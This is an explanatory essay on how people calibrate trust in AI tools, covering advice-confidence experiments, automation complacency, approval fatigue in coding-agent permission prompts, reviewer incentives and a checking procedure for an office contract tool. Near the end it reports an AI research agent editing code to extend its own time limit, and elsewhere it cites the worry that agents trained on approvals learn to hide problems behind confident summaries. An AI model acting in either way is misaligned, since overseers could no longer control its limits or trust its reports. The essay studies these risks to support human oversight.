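Even without feedback, people can see the confidence stated with the advice. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles. After answering each puzzle, participants saw advice from a simulated AI with high, medium or low stated confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right half the time.

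People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the AI gave correct advice with high confidence and wrong advice with low confidence, but by only 2 points when the confidence levels were reversed. People who had started with a wrong answer were more likely to keep it than to accept correct advice given with low confidence. They were more likely to accept correct advice if it came with high confidence.

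Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may account for some of this. But people also rated confident advice as clearly more useful than unconfident advice, and whether the confidence was justified made only a small difference to their ratings. Stated confidence can therefore help people a lot if it is accurate, but they are not good at telling whether it is.

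People also treat fluency as a cue to trust an AI. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, the AI talked 42% of people out of a correct answer when it could hold a conversation, and 17% when it could give only a one-line hint. The advice was wrong in both cases, so conversation made it more convincing but no more accurate. The AI also succeeded more often when its first message included flattery, but the researchers didn't vary flattery deliberately, so they can't be sure it caused the difference.

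Speed may matter too, though it is hard to separate from fluency. In the fourth experiment, the AI and human advisers both left about 30 seconds between messages, but the AI wrote about four times as much. Its speed, the amount it wrote or what it said might have impressed people. Testing whether speed alone makes people trust answers would require showing them identical answers after different delays.

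People can also judge an adviser by whether it agrees with them. Jones and colleagues cite Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), who found that people could tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback because they trusted those who confidently agreed with them. This works if people's initial answers are usually right. Jones and colleagues removed the cue by making sure the adviser agreed with each student in half of the first four conversations, and that the student had been right about half of those questions. In everyday life, people may therefore learn more about an adviser's accuracy without feedback than these students did, at least on subjects they know well.

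Agreement with an AI can mislead people when both rely on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of people who treat an AI's advice as independent of what they already know, even when it isn't. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

Suppose an employee thinks a contract's notice period is equally likely to be 30 or 60 days. She reads the first page and becomes 80% sure it is 60, or odds of 4 to 1. The tool, which she knows is right 80% of the time, also says 60. If the tool used separate evidence, she can multiply her odds by the tool's, also 4 to 1, to get 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if it based its answer on the same first page, its agreement adds nothing and she should still be 80% sure.

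In the model, the effect of this mistake depends on how much the person's evidence overlaps with the AI's. With little overlap, the AI's advice helps despite the double counting. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes decisions worse than no advice, but a better AI can make up for the harm. With a lot of overlap, it is always better to leave the decision entirely to either the person or the AI. The model shows how agreement could mislead people, but measuring how often this happens requires experiments.

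### Following answers that are wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested 1,372 people on problems where the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In a classic problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers secretly controlled whether its answers were right.

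People who consulted the assistant followed it 93% of the time when it was right and about 80% of the time when it was wrong, so they caught some errors, but not many. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The percentages exclude people who didn't consult the assistant, who may have been more sure of their own answers.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied whether people would admit that they didn't know an answer. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

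In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, and those who could ask for AI advice declined 3% of the time. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while people's average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100. The effect on declining to answer was similar when the advice appeared automatically.

Money helped a little when people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. They asked for advice slightly less often and gave more correct answers. In the two experiments where they were reminded of the money before every question, people with AI advice also declined more often, but still no more than 8% of the time.

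These results don't show that AI usually makes people less accurate, because of how the researchers chose the questions. The researchers say they didn't aim to show this, and newer models got many of the same questions right. It was reasonable for people to expect an AI to know about films, but their trust lacked functional specificity. An AI that can summarise a film's plot may not know what colour the uniforms were, and nothing in its answer warned people of that.

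### What would settle the question

These experiments mostly compare people who find out the truth after every answer with people who never do. Many people who use AI at work find out only some of the time. The office knows whether 40 of its 200 summaries were right, and it may learn about a few more when a supplier points out a missed deadline.

The experiments also use advisers that are easier to tell apart than real tools. Jones and colleagues compared advisers that were always right, right half the time or never right. The office may need to tell a tool that is right 99% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time. The 90% tool would give four correct answers in a row about two times in three, so four conversations would usually be too few to show the difference, even with perfect feedback.

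A more useful experiment would follow several hundred people for a few months as they use an AI tool in their jobs. Researchers could secretly give the tool different error rates for different kinds of document, such as 1%, 5% and 20%, and correct the mistakes before they did any harm. They could randomly vary how many of the correct answers people saw, and how soon. They would need to record which of the tool's answers people checked, as well as how much people said they trusted it. A study of this length could also show whether people check less over time.

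If people shown the correct answer for only one document in ten still checked most often the kinds of document the tool gets wrong most, the feedback many workplaces already have would be enough to keep trust roughly in line with accuracy. But if people had to see nearly all the correct answers before they checked this way, the office staff's growing trust in their tool would be very weak evidence of its accuracy.

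## How long good service affects checking

After a run of good results, the office's staff stopped comparing the contract tool's summaries with the contracts. Engineers call it automation complacency when people monitor a machine less because it has worked well. Nguyen would say the staff no longer ask whether the tool will work. But people can also check less while still having doubts, because checking takes effort and rarely turns up an error.

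Checking can get worse for two reasons. People are bad at noticing rare events, even when they try hard. And as errors become rarer, each check is less likely to find one, so reviewers have less reason to try.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored a set of gauges and corrected faults. People had to spot any faults it missed. The system caught the same share of faults throughout for some people, while for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse than the others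 at catching the faults it missed.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a version with 24 people in more detail. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. The system caught 14 of them at its high setting and 9 at its low one. People whose system varied soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while the detection rate of people with a constant system stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers turned the system off. People who had used the constant system then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the others.

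The constant system's reliability made no significant difference. People did about as badly with a system that missed seven faults in 16 as with one that missed two. Each of these groups had only about six people, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a difference. Still, the result suggests that people stop looking when a machine's performance is steady, even if it isn't very good. The researchers attributed this to people forming a view of a steady machine early on and not revising it.

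Having other work also affected how well people checked. When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught faults very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. In the 24-person version, the researchers had told people to focus on steering and fuel, so some of the neglect may have been a reasonable way to divide their attention. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* compares people's monitoring in earlier experiments with a mathematically optimal strategy. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than others did, but they became more efficient over time, which would be surprising if they were simply growing careless.

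Experience doesn't seem to prevent complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found it in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

Reviewers who look at every item can also miss errors because the errors are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so verifying very accurate output can take more effort than verifying less accurate output. A better tool may still leave fewer errors overall, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of errors when the tool gets one summary in ten wrong, but only 50% when it gets one in 1,000 wrong. After her review, one summary in 100 still contains an error in the first case, compared with one in 2,000 in the second.

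### Approving an agent's work

People who supervise AI agents have a similar monitoring job. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session that included a permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in the session, but about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

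Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to replace most permission requests with an automatic check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer who might delete her own files. The fall from 17% to 5% could be partly because people who click through requests without reading them get through more, and so are more likely to reach 50. But we would also expect a fall if people paid less attention after a long run of harmless requests.

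*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a visible failure makes people more careful. The researchers asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others, it contained a mistake that made an automatic test fail, and on the remaining two, it contained a "silent" mistake that the test didn't detect. The researchers had warned people that passing the test didn't guarantee correct code.

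People fixed 28 of 71 silent mistakes. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the mistake and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found it.

People caught a silent mistake in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when they did one task with correct code in between. One success may have been enough to make people relax again. But the 11 tasks came from just six people. People who hadn't yet seen a visible failure in that round caught 39% of silent mistakes, and a failure followed by a success seems unlikely to leave people less careful than no failure at all, so the 1 in 11 result probably exaggerates the effect.

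People caught 51% of silent mistakes in the second half of the experiment, up from 28%, after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out. This suggests that feedback can help people's checking recover, although practice with the tasks may also have helped.

### Why checking stops paying

As AI becomes more reliable, motivating people to oversee it properly costs more. The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the "human-AI contracting paradox".

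Suppose, for simplicity, that checking a summary takes the reviewer 1 unit of effort and always finds an error if there is one. If the tool gets a share p of its summaries wrong, she needs 1/p checks on average to find one error, so the reward per error caught must be at least 1/p units to make checking worth her while. That is 10 units if the tool is wrong 10% of the time, and 1,000 units if it is wrong 0.1% of the time.

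This reward wouldn't cost the employer more per check as the tool improved, because the reviewer would earn it less often. She would average 1 unit per check at either error rate. But at 0.1% she would typically go 1,000 checks between payments, and few people would accept earning a living that way.

Employers more often pay for correct work, which makes it much more expensive to get a reviewer to check. Suppose the employer pays R units for each correct summary, and checking one takes effort worth 1 unit to her. If she approves everything without reading it, she still gets paid for nearly all of the summaries. Checking raises the chance that a summary is correct from 1 − p to 1, so it earns her only pR more on average. She will check only if pR is at least 1, so R has to be at least 1/p. At an error rate of 0.1%, the employer must pay at least 1,000 units per summary to get her to check.

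In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove more generally that if pay depends linearly on the number of correct outputs, and workers care only about their average pay, the pay needed to keep them checking rises at least in proportion to 1/p. Other schemes based on accuracy may slow the increase, but the pay still grows without limit as p approaches zero. Checking a random sample of the workers' output doesn't avoid this, because nearly all of the sample will be correct whether or not they checked it.

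Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant errors and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one she corrects. Her reward for checking then depends on how often the employer plants errors, not on how often the tool makes them. In the simplified version, if 5% of summaries contained a planted error, a bonus of 20 units would be enough however good the tool became.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, an employer that can't find an affordable way to keep people checking can delay using the better AI, accept the occasional failure, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. It also helps if the AI's weaknesses are predictable. If the contract tool made nearly all its mistakes on handwritten amendments, a reviewer who read only contracts with such amendments would find errors often enough to stay interested.

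The paradox arises only if the employer wants the checks. If an error cost the employer 200 units and occurred once in 1,000 summaries, the employer would lose an average of 0.2 units per summary by not checking. A check costs 1 unit, so the employer should be glad if the reviewer stopped. If an error cost 5,000 units, the employer would lose an average of 5 units per summary without checks and would want her to continue, but she would have little reason to unless much of that loss fell on her.

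*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this difference between workers and employers. A worker decides whether to give a task to an AI and how carefully to check the result. Her benefit from checking is proportional to the AI's error rate, so it shrinks as the AI improves. She may sensibly choose to check less than her employer would like, even if she knows exactly how accurate the AI is. In the model, she generally does best by either doing all the work herself or delegating all of it, so a tiny difference in how well two workers can check may make them behave very differently.

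A worker may have reason to follow an AI that is less accurate than she is. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), people weigh the accuracy they would gain by solving a problem themselves against the effort. Suppose being right is worth 20 units more than being wrong, and solving the problem takes 1 unit of effort. Someone who would be right 90% of the time can expect 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17 units if she solves it herself, but 0.86 × 20 = 17.2 units if she copies an AI that is right 86% of the time.

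### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people put in less effort when they have a better AI. He hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview, based on 44 job applications each. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters were paid about $40 an hour on average and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

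Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was correct about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or practically always. He told those with an AI how accurate it was. The recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback, then judged the other 32 without feedback. The results below cover the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check and are adjusted for differences between the groups.

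| AI's accuracy | Followed the AI | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

The clearest result is that recruiters spent about ten seconds longer on each application with the 75% AI than with the 85% AI. Recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI, so the difference is better explained by the weaker AI making people work harder than by the better one making them lazy.

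The evidence is weak for Dell'Acqua's best-known conclusion, that recruiters did better with the worse AI. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The difference was larger on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence in each decision, but it was still only borderline statistically significant (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

The recruiters with the 85% AI were right only 74% of the time because they often overruled it when it was right, not because they followed it too much. If they had copied all its recommendations, they would have been right about 85% of the time. Those with the 75% AI spent 50% longer on each application than recruiters with no AI, and did about as well as if they had copied it. The experiment is good evidence that people adjust their effort to an AI's accuracy, but the recruiters could have checked less without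 becoming less accurate.

The participants also learned their AI's accuracy from instructions and a few practice rounds, so the experiment can't show how months of good service affect people.

### How users of a coding agent change with experience

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, Anthropic's February 2026 study, covers people who began using its AI agent Claude Code after 19 September 2025. New users let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

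On one reading, this is complacency. Users see that most of the agent's actions are harmless, get tired of approving them and stop looking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The experiment with 1,053 testers is consistent with this.

On the other reading, experienced users supervise the agent better. They stop approving every small step and instead watch for signs of trouble, intervening when they see them. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* takes this view, saying that these users interrupt more often when something seems unusual. This reading also helps explain why users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, according to Anthropic's later figures. A plan is a better place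 to catch a misunderstanding than a single command. But people may reject a plan because they would prefer to do the job another way, so the 39% doesn't measure how many mistakes they caught.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of good supervision than it looks. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by saying no, while someone who has turned approvals off has to interrupt it. So interruptions could rise even if the amount of supervision stays the same. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, where it goes wrong more often. And the number of interruptions doesn't show whether people stopped the agent at the right moments.

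Other things could explain the rise in automatic approval:

- People who didn't trust the agent may have given up before reaching 750 sessions. The average would then rise even if nobody changed their habits.
- Claude Code asked for approval by default. Anthropic acknowledges that some people may have always wanted more independence for the agent and changed the setting once they knew the product.
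- The models improved during the same months, so the same level of caution could have justified fewer approvals.

Changes to the default settings will make later figures even harder to interpret. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most approvals with an automatic check by default in new sessions on several of its plans. A user who accepts that setting may not have decided how far to trust the agent.

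Interviews suggest that people sometimes check less on purpose and sometimes without noticing. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, most of them students. One described checking the AI's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they checked important work and let unimportant work through, which can be sensible. But one admitted that, when busy, they might not notice the lapse. Another became careful again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. These recollections can't show how common each kind of lapse is, partly because people can't report lapses they never discovered.

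### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people get worse at supervising agents the longer they do it. People who leave the work to an agent get less practice at it, so they become worse at recognising mistakes. They also lose track of what the agent is doing, which makes it harder to step in. If developers then train the agent on people's approvals, it may learn to produce work that people approve easily, such as confident summaries that hide problems.

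A complacent reviewer can start paying attention again, but one who has lost her skill may look carefully at a mistake and not recognise it. After two years of reading only summaries, an employee might no longer notice that a liability clause is unusual.

Mitchell and colleagues build on "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the practice people need for when it fails. The evidence about AI agents is newer and more limited. Much of it comes from people's own reports or from studies showing that people take shortcuts when they judge AI output. It lacks studies that follow overseers for months and measure whether they catch fewer mistakes.

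Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment supports part of the argument. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent mistakes and the six beginners 17%, so skill seems to matter for oversight. But people with more experience of AI agents did about as well as others. If using agents quickly destroyed the ability to check them, we might expect these people to have done worse, though the study was too small to rule out a gradual decline.

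One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for people to judge, whereas an agent acts and asks people to authorise a plan in progress. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Their contrast with search engines is fair for agents that can delete files or send money, but less persuasive for a contract tool that returns a page of text, which a reviewer can read at her own pace.

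### When less checking is rational

A check is worth making if the errors it would prevent cost more, on average, than the check. In an earlier example, not checking renewal dates cost the office £2 per contract on average, and not checking liability limits cost it £500. If each check takes £10 of staff time, staff should stop checking every date but keep checking every liability limit.

The error rate in this calculation must come from checked results, so the 160 unchecked summaries don't count. The calculation also leaves out what people learn from checking. If nobody ever compares a date with a contract, nobody will find out that an update has made the tool worse, so even an office that rightly stops checking every date has a reason to check some.

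How long people spend checking doesn't show whether they are being rational or careless. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models a worker who keeps checking until another minute of it isn't worth the time. As the AI gets better, her checking time falls with the logarithm of its error rate.

For example, suppose that every three and a half minutes of checking finds half of the remaining errors, and that checking is no longer worthwhile once only one summary in 1,000 contains an error. The worker should then spend about 23 minutes on a summary from a tool with a 10% error rate, about 12 minutes if the rate is 1%, and no time if it is 0.1%. In each case, about one summary in 1,000 will still contain an error when she has finished.

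Suppose a colleague wrongly believes that the 1% tool has a 0.1% error rate. He doesn't check at all, saves 12 minutes per summary and lets through ten times as many errors. A manager who measured only speed would think he was the better worker. The model predicts that overtrust makes work faster but worse. Tests were consistent with this, but they used AI reviewers, so they don't show how people behave.

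The number of errors that get through is therefore better evidence than time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and for people who disagree with an agent less and less often. Both could be signs of carelessness, but they would also happen if the agent had improved and people had noticed. People's confidence is no better a guide. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

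Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing the stakes or the tool's error rate. Someone who has cut back on checking for good reasons should check more when a mistake would do more harm, or when she learns that the tool has got worse, while someone who is merely used to the tool will probably keep checking as little as before.

The best test for Claude Code would follow the same users from their first session to their 750th, with the same model and similar tasks. Researchers could occasionally insert a harmless command that looked dangerous and record whether the user stopped it. If users approved fewer actions individually over time but still stopped as many of these commands, they would have learned to supervise the agent with less effort. If they stopped fewer, the rise in automatic approval would look more like complacency, unless they had good reason to think such commands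 had become too rare to be worth watching for.

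## How to set trust in an AI tool in practice

Staff tend to check a reliable tool less over time, and they are poor judges of when to look closer. The office would do better to decide in advance what to check. A workable procedure has five steps: sort the work, check whatever is worth the effort, sample the rest, restart the count when something changes, and test the checkers.

### Sorting the work

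A single level of trust for the whole tool would be too high for some items and too low for others. The office should list typed contracts, scans and contracts with handwritten amendments separately, because a good record on one kind is weak evidence of how well the tool handles the others. Within each kind, it should write down roughly how much harm a mistake in each item would do.

A wrong billing address might cost £100 in late fees and phone calls. A wrong notice period might cost £1,000 by tying the office to an unwanted supplier for a few more months, and an overlooked penalty clause might cost £5,000. These figures are guesses, but the costs differ so much that rough guesses will do. Whoever deals with the consequences of a mistake is the best person to make these guesses, and that may not be the person who reads the summaries.

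Advice on which suppliers to keep doesn't belong on the list, because nobody can measure its error rate.

### When a check is worth making

Suppose the tool gets an item wrong with probability p, and each error costs the office L. Using the item unchecked then costs p × L on average. A checker who catches a share d of the errors saves p × d × L on average, and each check costs c in staff time. A check is therefore worth making when

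p × d × L > c

or, put another way, when p is higher than c/(d × L).

Suppose a check takes 20 minutes and costs £10, and checkers catch 80% of errors. For a penalty clause worth £5,000, the threshold is 10/(0.8 × 5,000), or 0.25%. For a billing address worth £100, it is 12.5%. The rule of three then gives the number of clean checks that would rule out an error rate above each threshold:

| Item | Cost of an error | Check if the error rate is above | Clean checks needed to stop, if checkers miss nothing | Clean checks needed to stop, if they miss one error in five |
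|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing address | £100 | 12.5% | about 24 | about 30 |
| Notice period | £1,000 | 1.25% | about 240 | about 300 |
| Penalty clause | £5,000 | 0.25% | about 1,200 | about 1,500 |

The office's 40 clean checks put the error rate below 7.2%, or below about 9% if the checkers missed one error in five. Both figures are under 12.5%, so staff no longer need to check every billing address. But if only 4 of those 40 contracts had handwritten amendments, the error rate for such contracts could be as high as 53%, so staff should keep checking their addresses.

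An office that handles 200 contracts a year would need six years to collect 1,200 checks of penalty clauses, and the vendor would almost certainly have changed the model by then. The office should keep checking every penalty clause unless the vendor or other customers can supply results from many similar contracts.

Every figure in the last column equals 3L/c, which does not depend on d. When checkers miss more errors, the office needs a longer record to rule out a given error rate. But their checks are also worth less, which raises the threshold, and the two effects cancel out. The office can therefore decide when to stop checking without knowing how good its checkers are, provided that the people who built up the record were as careful as those who would do the checking.

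A checker who missed every error would also produce a clean record. The office would be right to stop paying for her checks, but the record wouldn't show that the tool was accurate.

These numbers are cautious because they use the highest error rate that is plausible given the record. An office that only wanted to keep its average costs down could instead use the expected error rate, which falls to 0.25% after about 400 clean checks, assuming a uniform prior and checkers who miss nothing. The cautious figure makes more sense for a loss that the office could hardly afford, since the rule treats one loss of £500,000 as no worse than 5,000 losses of £100.

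The cost of a check also depends on what else the checker is doing. Much of the 20 minutes goes on finding and reading the contract. Once she has it open to check the penalty clause, looking at the billing address might cost only £1 more. The threshold for the address then falls from 12.5% to 1.25%. Forty clean checks don't rule out an error rate above that, so she should look.

### Sampling what nobody checks

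Once staff stop checking every billing address, they should keep checking a random sample, so that they notice if the tool gets worse.

Suppose staff check 10 of the next 100 summaries, and the tool's error rate has just jumped to 10%. Each check has a 10% chance of meeting an error and an 80% chance of catching it, so it has an 8% chance of revealing the problem. The chance that at least one of the ten checks does so is

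1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.8)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%

If staff keep checking one summary in ten, the chance rises to 81% after 200 summaries and 92% after 300. But if the error rate rose to only 2%, the first ten checks would have just a 15% chance of revealing it. A small sample is much more likely to reveal a large rise in errors than a slight one.

Staff should take larger samples of items where an unnoticed rise in the error rate would cost more. A 10% error rate wouldn't justify checking every billing address, because the threshold is 12.5%. For notice periods the threshold is 1.25%, and a jump to 10% would cost the office an average of £100 per unchecked contract. Checking 36 notice periods instead of 10 would give the office a 95% chance of noticing that jump.

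One error in the sample doesn't prove that the tool has got worse. Even if the error rate is still 1%, about 8% of samples of ten will contain an error. Suppose the summaries come in batches of 100, and the error rate is 10% in one batch out of every 20 and 1% in the rest. When a sample contains an error, there is only a 28% chance that it came from a bad batch. It is sensible to check another 30 or 40 summaries of the same kind before deciding whether to stop using the tool.

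### Starting the count again

A track record applies only to a particular version of a tool doing a particular kind of task. When the vendor replaces the model, or staff start using the tool for a new kind of work, such as leases, the office should start a new one.

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, had 300 people judge a simulated AI's identifications of shapes or animals. The AI was right 80% of the time in the first ten rounds, 20% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten. Before the last ten, some people saw an apology from the AI, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better or a notice that its model had been updated. Others saw no message.

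Announcing an update raised trust the most. People who saw the announcement trusted the AI about 0.7 points more, on a seven-point scale, than people who saw no message, and more than they had trusted it before it failed. Some recovery was reasonable because the AI had improved, but it had only returned to its original accuracy, and it was equally accurate for every group. After an update is announced, users have reason to think the old record may no longer apply, but they still don't know whether the new version is better.

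In the same experiment, trust spread from one task to another. People could easily tell whether the AI had named a cat correctly, but not whether it was right about a markhor, a wild goat that few of them knew. The odds that they accepted its answer about an unfamiliar animal or shape were about 1.6 times as high if it had just been right about a familiar one. That is sensible if the AI tends to be accurate on unfamiliar items when it is accurate on familiar ones. In the office, however, staff who know their largest suppliers' renewal dates might see that the tool gets these right and start to trust it with penalty clauses, on which nobody has tested it.

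When the office starts again with a new version, it can reuse the 40 contracts for which it already knows the right answers. Running each one through the new version and comparing the results takes much less than 20 minutes. If the new version gets them all right, the office has 40 clean checks for it on those kinds of contract, as long as the vendor hasn't used the same contracts to train it. If the vendor doesn't announce its updates, staff can rerun a few of the 40 every month.

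### Testing the checkers

Airports already test people who look for rare problems. Threat image projection software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener presses a button if she notices it, and the software shows a message afterward, whether she caught the test image or missed it. Screeners get more practice than they would from real threats alone, and managers learn what share of the planted threats the screeners catch.

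The office can do the same with its summaries. Suppose the manager changes one item in each of 20 summaries and the checkers find 16 of the changes. Her best estimate of d is 80%, but with only 20 tests, the true figure could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. This uncertainty has little effect on what to check, since across that range the threshold for a penalty clause only falls from about 0.36% to 0.21%. But it greatly affects the estimate of how many errors still get through, because a checker who catches 56% of them misses about seven times as many as one who catches 94%.

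Planted errors can mislead if they are easier to find than the tool's own. A notice period of 900 days is easy to spot, while one of 60 days that should be 90 looks normal. The manager should copy the kinds of mistake the tool has made. She needs a list of every planted error so she can correct them all before anyone acts on the summaries. Planting errors also gives reviewers a reason to keep looking as the tool improves.

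If the checkers do badly, their working conditions may be at fault. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that people can supervise an AI agent only if they know what it can do and can see what it is doing, control it and step in early enough. They want organisations to give supervisors time, training and authority along with the responsibility. Without these, supervisors take the blame for failures they had no real chance of preventing. In the office, ten checks take more than three hours. The manager has to put those hours in somebody's schedule and let that person suspend the tool.

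Agents also need checks on how they work. Passi and Singh describe an AI system for automating research, made by the company Sakana AI. When its experiments ran over their time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments run faster. Someone who read only the results might have missed this. If the office lets an agent handle whole renewals, the weekly sample should include the agent's emails to suppliers as well as the dates it enters in the calendar.

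### Outputs that need no trust in the tool

Sometimes people can verify an answer without relying on the tool that produced it. The clearest case is a mathematical proof written for a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step against fixed rules of logic. If Lean accepts the proof, it doesn't matter how often the AI that wrote it has been wrong, or whether the AI understood the mathematics. An AI that failed nine times out of ten would still be useful, because Lean would reject the nine failures.

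People no longer have to trust the AI, but they still have to trust the checking program and the formal statement. The program must be sound, which is easier to establish because its core is small and many people have examined it. The statement must mean what they think it means. Suppose someone wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the definition of "prime" mistakenly includes every odd number. The program will accept a trivial and correct proof of the wrong claim, since any even number n equals 1 + (n − 1), and both of those are odd.

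The checking rule explains why such cases are special. If an automatic check costs a penny and never misses an error, the threshold for an item worth £100 is 0.01%. The office might as well check everything, and it doesn't need a track record for the tool.

Few parts of a contract summary allow this. The office could require the tool to quote the words that support each answer, and have a simple program search the contract for the quotation. That would catch an invented clause with almost no effort. It wouldn't show whether a later amendment had replaced the clause, so a person would still have to check for amendments. Checking the answer with a second AI tool is weaker still, because both tools may make the same mistake.

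### Warnings, displays and other aids

Sampling and planted errors work regardless of how much the staff trust the tool. Designers have also tested aids meant to improve people's judgement while they use an AI. They have found it fairly easy to make people rely on AI less, but much harder to make them better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Cognitive forcing functions slow people down so that they think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives examples such as checklists and a rule that people must name an alternative before they accept a diagnosis. Another version makes people give their own answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), found that forcing functions reduced over-reliance on AI more than explanations of its recommendations did. But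 people tended to like and trust a design less when they performed better with it, and forcing functions most helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

For the contract tool, answering first means reading the contract, which is the work the tool is supposed to save. The method is still useful during a check, because if the checker writes down the notice period from the contract before she looks at the summary, the tool's figure can't influence how she reads the clause.

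**Changing how the advice looks.** *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three such changes on 400 people. Each person answered two hard logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, some of it deliberately bad, and answered again. One group saw the advice unchanged. For the others, the researchers added a reminder to verify it, coloured the words with the highest model uncertainty, or removed the final answer so that people had to work it out from the reasoning.

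The aids reduced over-reliance but generally didn't make reliance more appropriate. The researchers measured appropriate reliance by dividing how often people followed good advice by how often they followed bad advice. If people follow 60% of good advice and 40% of bad advice, the ratio is 1.5. If an aid cuts these figures to 45% and 30%, people make fewer mistakes by following the AI but more by ignoring it. The ratio is still 1.5, which means they have become more cautious but no better at spotting bad advice.

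One reason may be that the coloured words showed doubt about wording rather than facts. The model's probability for a word reflects how predictable the word is, so a model can split its probability between "ends" and "expires" while giving a wrong date a high probability. Also, everyone in the experiment, including the group with plain advice, answered before seeing the AI's answer, so the results can't show how much the aids would help people who see it straight away, as the office's staff do.

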